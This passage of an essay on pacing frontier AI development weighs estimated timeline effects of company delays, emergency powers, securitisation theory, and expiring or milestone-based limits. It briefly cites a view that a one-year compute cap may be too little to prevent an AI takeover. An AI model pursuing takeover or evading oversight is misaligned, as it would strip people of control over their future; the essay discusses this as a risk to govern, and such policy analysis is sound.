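| Six-week delay to one training run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
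| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

These figures are best read as rough comparisons, because they rest on the assumptions of one group that METR's findings had just surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that progress in AI was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without help from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. They then used METR's estimates to select which simulated futures to keep, and now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. But even if the estimate for Anthropic's delay is five times too low, the actual delay is only 10 to 15 days.

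Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right about the six weeks because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose half of a three-month lead by delaying, while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. That is a bad trade for a company acting alone, but a good argument for a rule that binds all AI companies, since a shared delay would leave their relative positions unchanged. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026), asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

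If the stakes are as high as advocates of urgency think, even two or three days matter. If a well-used year would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.03 points at the same rate, which is like saving nearly three million of the people now alive. About 400,000 people die in any two and a half days. So one company's decision can be well worth making even if it barely changes humanity's future. The estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, that could matter more than the days gained.

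Critics who want a halt think the effort is still far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Larsen and Dean think even the extra year from their cap would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more lasting.

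Safety research can also grow without any delay to AI if companies divert computing power from serving customers. In Gan's model (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026), doing this early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. However, the model limits how long anyone may delay a capability, and its results depend on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody knows.

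### The case for exceptional authority

Companies cannot bind their rivals, and if AI could start replacing human AI researchers in 2027, a law that takes three years to pass may come too late. A government with emergency powers could stop every large training run in its territory within days. Bostrom went further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), arguing that if some technology let small groups destroy civilisation, only very effective policing and strong global governance might stop them.

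Critics of the companies have another reason to want public authority. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei compares outside evaluators to banking regulators, but that banks obey regulators because the government can punish them. Amodei himself now wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. This would be an ordinary legal power, whereas an emergency power would let officials skip the process.

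In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how societies come to accept emergency powers, a process they called securitisation. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of something the audience values. If the audience agrees, it tolerates measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or rule by decree. The theory concerns how people come to treat something as a threat, so it can apply to both real and imaginary dangers.

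Sanders's speech fits the description, with humanity under threat. Talk of a race with China also fits it, with American power under threat. If Congress accepted Sanders's version, it might halt AI training, whereas a president who accepted the other might exempt AI companies from safety rules and give them public land and electricity. The result of declaring an emergency would depend on who holds the emergency powers and what they fear most, and Trump has said that fears about AI are overblown.

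Elaine Scarry's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) rejects the assumption that an emergency leaves no time to deliberate. Her main concern is nuclear weapons, which let a president kill millions of people without asking Congress or anyone else. She argues that people respond well to emergencies when they have deliberated beforehand. A rescuer giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation acts within seconds, but follows practised steps that others worked out carefully. Swiss fallout shelters and mutual-aid agreements between Canadian towns also depend on decisions made before an emergency.

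Nobody can rehearse a first encounter with superintelligence the way people rehearse resuscitation. But governments and companies can decide in advance who may order a halt, on what evidence, and how others can check that it has happened. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. This preparation is urgent because people have to do it before the emergency, and it gives nobody exceptional power in the meantime.

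### Emergency powers that do not end

Emergency measures often outlast the reasons for them. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then parliament contained only Nazis and their guests, and it renewed the act. A milder case is the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Under American law such declarations lapse unless the president renews them each year, and presidents renewed this one for more than four decades.

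An AI emergency would be especially hard to end, because once people know how to build superintelligence, someone could always try. The government would have a lasting reason to watch large computers and the people who use them. If it also kept the most capable AI for itself, it would have much of what a ruler needs for lock-in. Each extension of its emergency powers could make the next one easier, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Measures meant to keep humanity's future open could therefore lead to lock-in without a coup.

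Not every restriction is dangerous. A cap on training reduces the power of the companies it covers, and it creates a new danger only if its enforcer gains power it could use against everyone else. Inspectors who can count chips have much less of that power than an agency that controls the only superintelligence.

### Commitments with an end date

One way to reduce the danger is to have treaties and laws lapse on a fixed date unless people choose to renew them. This could also make agreement easier, because a country unsure about a permanent ban might accept a two-year one, and people would know more about AI when they decided whether to renew it.

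Emergency powers could also end when a milestone is met. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. The limits would partly depend on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but warn that companies could game the measure. Companies would also have a motive to declare the milestone met too soon, while an agency that enjoyed its powers might never declare it met. A fixed date is harder to manipulate, but it may arrive before anyone has made AI safe.

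*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring companies to test each new version of a model for a set number of days before using it for anything else, with a narrow exception for emergencies. An outside auditor could release one named version early, only to deal with a particular incident, and a separate public body would have to confirm or revoke that decision within a fixed time. A national emergency power could follow the same pattern, with a stated purpose and an early review by people who did not grant it.

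Expiry dates on emergency powers sometimes work. Congress set an end date for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, extended them repeatedly, and let them lapse in March 2020. This took more than eighteen years, even though legislators were free to refuse renewal. The expiry date in Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 achieved nothing, because the people voting on renewal no longer had a free choice. The renewal vote therefore has to belong to a body that the holder of the power cannot appoint, dismiss or intimidate.

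While a temporary limit on AI is in force, companies can accumulate chips and better methods, then use them all at once when it ends, so progress might jump just as the protection disappears. Lifting the limit in stages would reduce that danger. It is harder to undo what an authority builds for itself in the meantime. If a government spends two years developing the world's most capable AI under a temporary law, it will still have that AI after the law expires. An agency with temporary power to stop others from building such systems should therefore have no power to build or use them itself.
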